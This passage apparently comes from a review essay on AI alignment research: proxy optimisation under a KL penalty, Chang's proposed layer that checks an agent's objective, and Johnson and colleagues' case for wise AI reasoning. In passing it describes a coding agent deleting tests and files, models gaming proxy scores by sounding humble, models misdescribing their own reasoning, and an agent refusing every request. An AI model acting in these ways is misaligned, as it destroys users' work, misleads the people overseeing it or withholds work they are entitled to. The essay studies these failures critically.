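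*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes a related claim, that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue their goals far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Its formal criticism is mainly of an older theorem about power-seeking, so it doesn't refute Marklund and colleagues, but it does suggest that the gap needs more support than the example of a robot that rearranges the world.

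Marklund and colleagues also note that developers usually freeze a model before deploying it, and that a frozen model does not explicitly optimise an objective. They leave it to later research to determine whether it might behave as if it did.

### The right amount of capability

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited agent can be useful with very little information about what people want. Let P₀ be an even mixture of the policies that look best to someone with no information. The limited agent chooses a mixture P that maximises

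$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\text{proxy}]-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

The KL term penalises the agent for moving away from P₀. When λ is close to 0, the agent stays close to P₀, and as λ grows it approaches full optimisation. No matter how few bits the proxy may carry, some proxy and some λ above zero give better results than P₀, provided that the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in how well they actually work. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

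The result guarantees only that a suitable pair exists. It doesn't show that a developer's actual proxy has a useful λ, or how to find one. Limiting a system's capability enough to prevent a catastrophe may also leave it too weak to find a cure for cancer.

As an alternative, Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the system keep learning what people want while it works, for example by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorems don't cover this approach. Such a system could avoid many mistakes, but it may also change the preferences it learns from, as Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob shows.

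### Questioning the objective before acting

*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) proposes that an AI system should examine its objective before optimising it. For example, a coding agent told to clean up a repository might delete tests, rewrite the documentation and remove inconvenient files. The repository may look tidier, but it would be less reliable and harder to repair.

Chang would add a layer above the agent that must state three commitments before the agent acts: the horizon over which consequences count, the people whose interests count, and the losses that nobody could safely undo. It may not ignore any of them without saying so. One component rewrites the objective to reflect these commitments, and another checks whether the proposed action is acceptable, for example whether it deceives anyone. If the two disagree, a controller can choose a reversible holding action, refer the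 decision to a person or refuse. People can change the rules through a separate channel. For the repository, the layer might let the agent archive files but require it to ask before deleting tests.

The layer keeps its assessments separate because a single score would let a large long-term gain outweigh harm to people the original objective left out.

The commitment on irreversible losses looks the most practical. Checking whether a file has a backup doesn't require anyone to know the true value, and stopping early is much more useful when people can still undo the damage. The other commitments raise familiar difficulties. Choosing a long enough horizon requires the layer to predict late effects, and counting everyone affected requires it to identify whom the action will reach. Chang leaves the formulas for all of this to later work.

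Chang supports the design with eight cases. Odysseus binds himself before he hears the Sirens because he knows their song will corrupt his judgement, which suggests that the channel for changing the rules should refuse some requests. A surgeon has to cut a patient, so a ban on all harm would be a poor rule. Such cases help specify what the layer should do, but Chang acknowledges that they are "not measurements" and that the paper doesn't show that the layer would work.

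### Whether intelligence would be enough

A critic could reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would do all this anyway. An agent can reach almost any goal more reliably if it looks far ahead, considers how its actions affect people and avoids losses it can't repair.

Chang answers that intelligence helps a system pursue a goal but gives it no authority to question the goal. Chang draws here on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* that intelligence and final goals are logically independent, and adds that flattery and invented answers have persisted in language models through several generations of improvement.

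In the happiness and beauty example, a more intelligent system might understand that people care about beauty, but if its objective were happiness alone, it would still reduce beauty to zero unless beauty helped to produce happiness. The critic is therefore wrong to expect intelligence to repair the objective. But orthogonality shows only that great intelligence could go with a bad goal, not that it usually will, and it doesn't show that good judgement has to come from a separate layer. Training older Claude models to give ethical advice improved their own conduct without such a layer, and Chang concedes that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom isn't sharp.

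### Good reasoning instead of the right values

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) defines wisdom as a set of reasoning strategies for *intractable* problems, such as those where people can't compare the values at stake or list the possible outcomes. People approach these problems with rules of thumb, stories and formal methods, which often conflict. *Metacognition*, or thinking about one's own thinking, helps them notice missing information, choose between conflicting strategies and reject absurd results. In one example, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history.

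Johnson and colleagues suggest aligning AI systems to good strategies of this kind instead of to the "right" values, because people disagree about values and later generations may reject today's. If asked to improve a school, such a system might find out what parents and staff would most regret losing, identify where they disagree, and propose a trial with one year group. It might also use a simple rule instead of an elaborate optimisation when data are scarce, because simple rules are less prone to overfitting. Jiang and colleagues found that short planning horizons also reduce overfitting.

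Training a system to reason like this is difficult because developers usually reward its outputs, and an output can please a judge for the wrong reasons. Johnson and colleagues suggest first training a model to recognise when a situation calls for a strategy such as humility, then training it to apply that strategy. Another option is to reward the model only when both its strategy and its answer are right. Human raters could score its reasoning about social dilemmas, but their scores would be another proxy, which a model might raise just by sounding humble. Johnson and colleagues also note that models often misdescribe how they reached an answer.

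Johnson and colleagues also accept that an AI system's wisdom might differ from human wisdom in ways that harm people, and they recommend introducing such systems slowly. They still prefer trying to build wise AI to continuing on the present course, in which capabilities advance quickly without wise metacognition.

Neither paper tests the system it proposes. A useful first experiment would give agents vague jobs, such as cleaning up a repository, and count the irreversible losses with and without the proposed safeguards. It should also count unfinished jobs, because an agent that refused every request would cause no losses.
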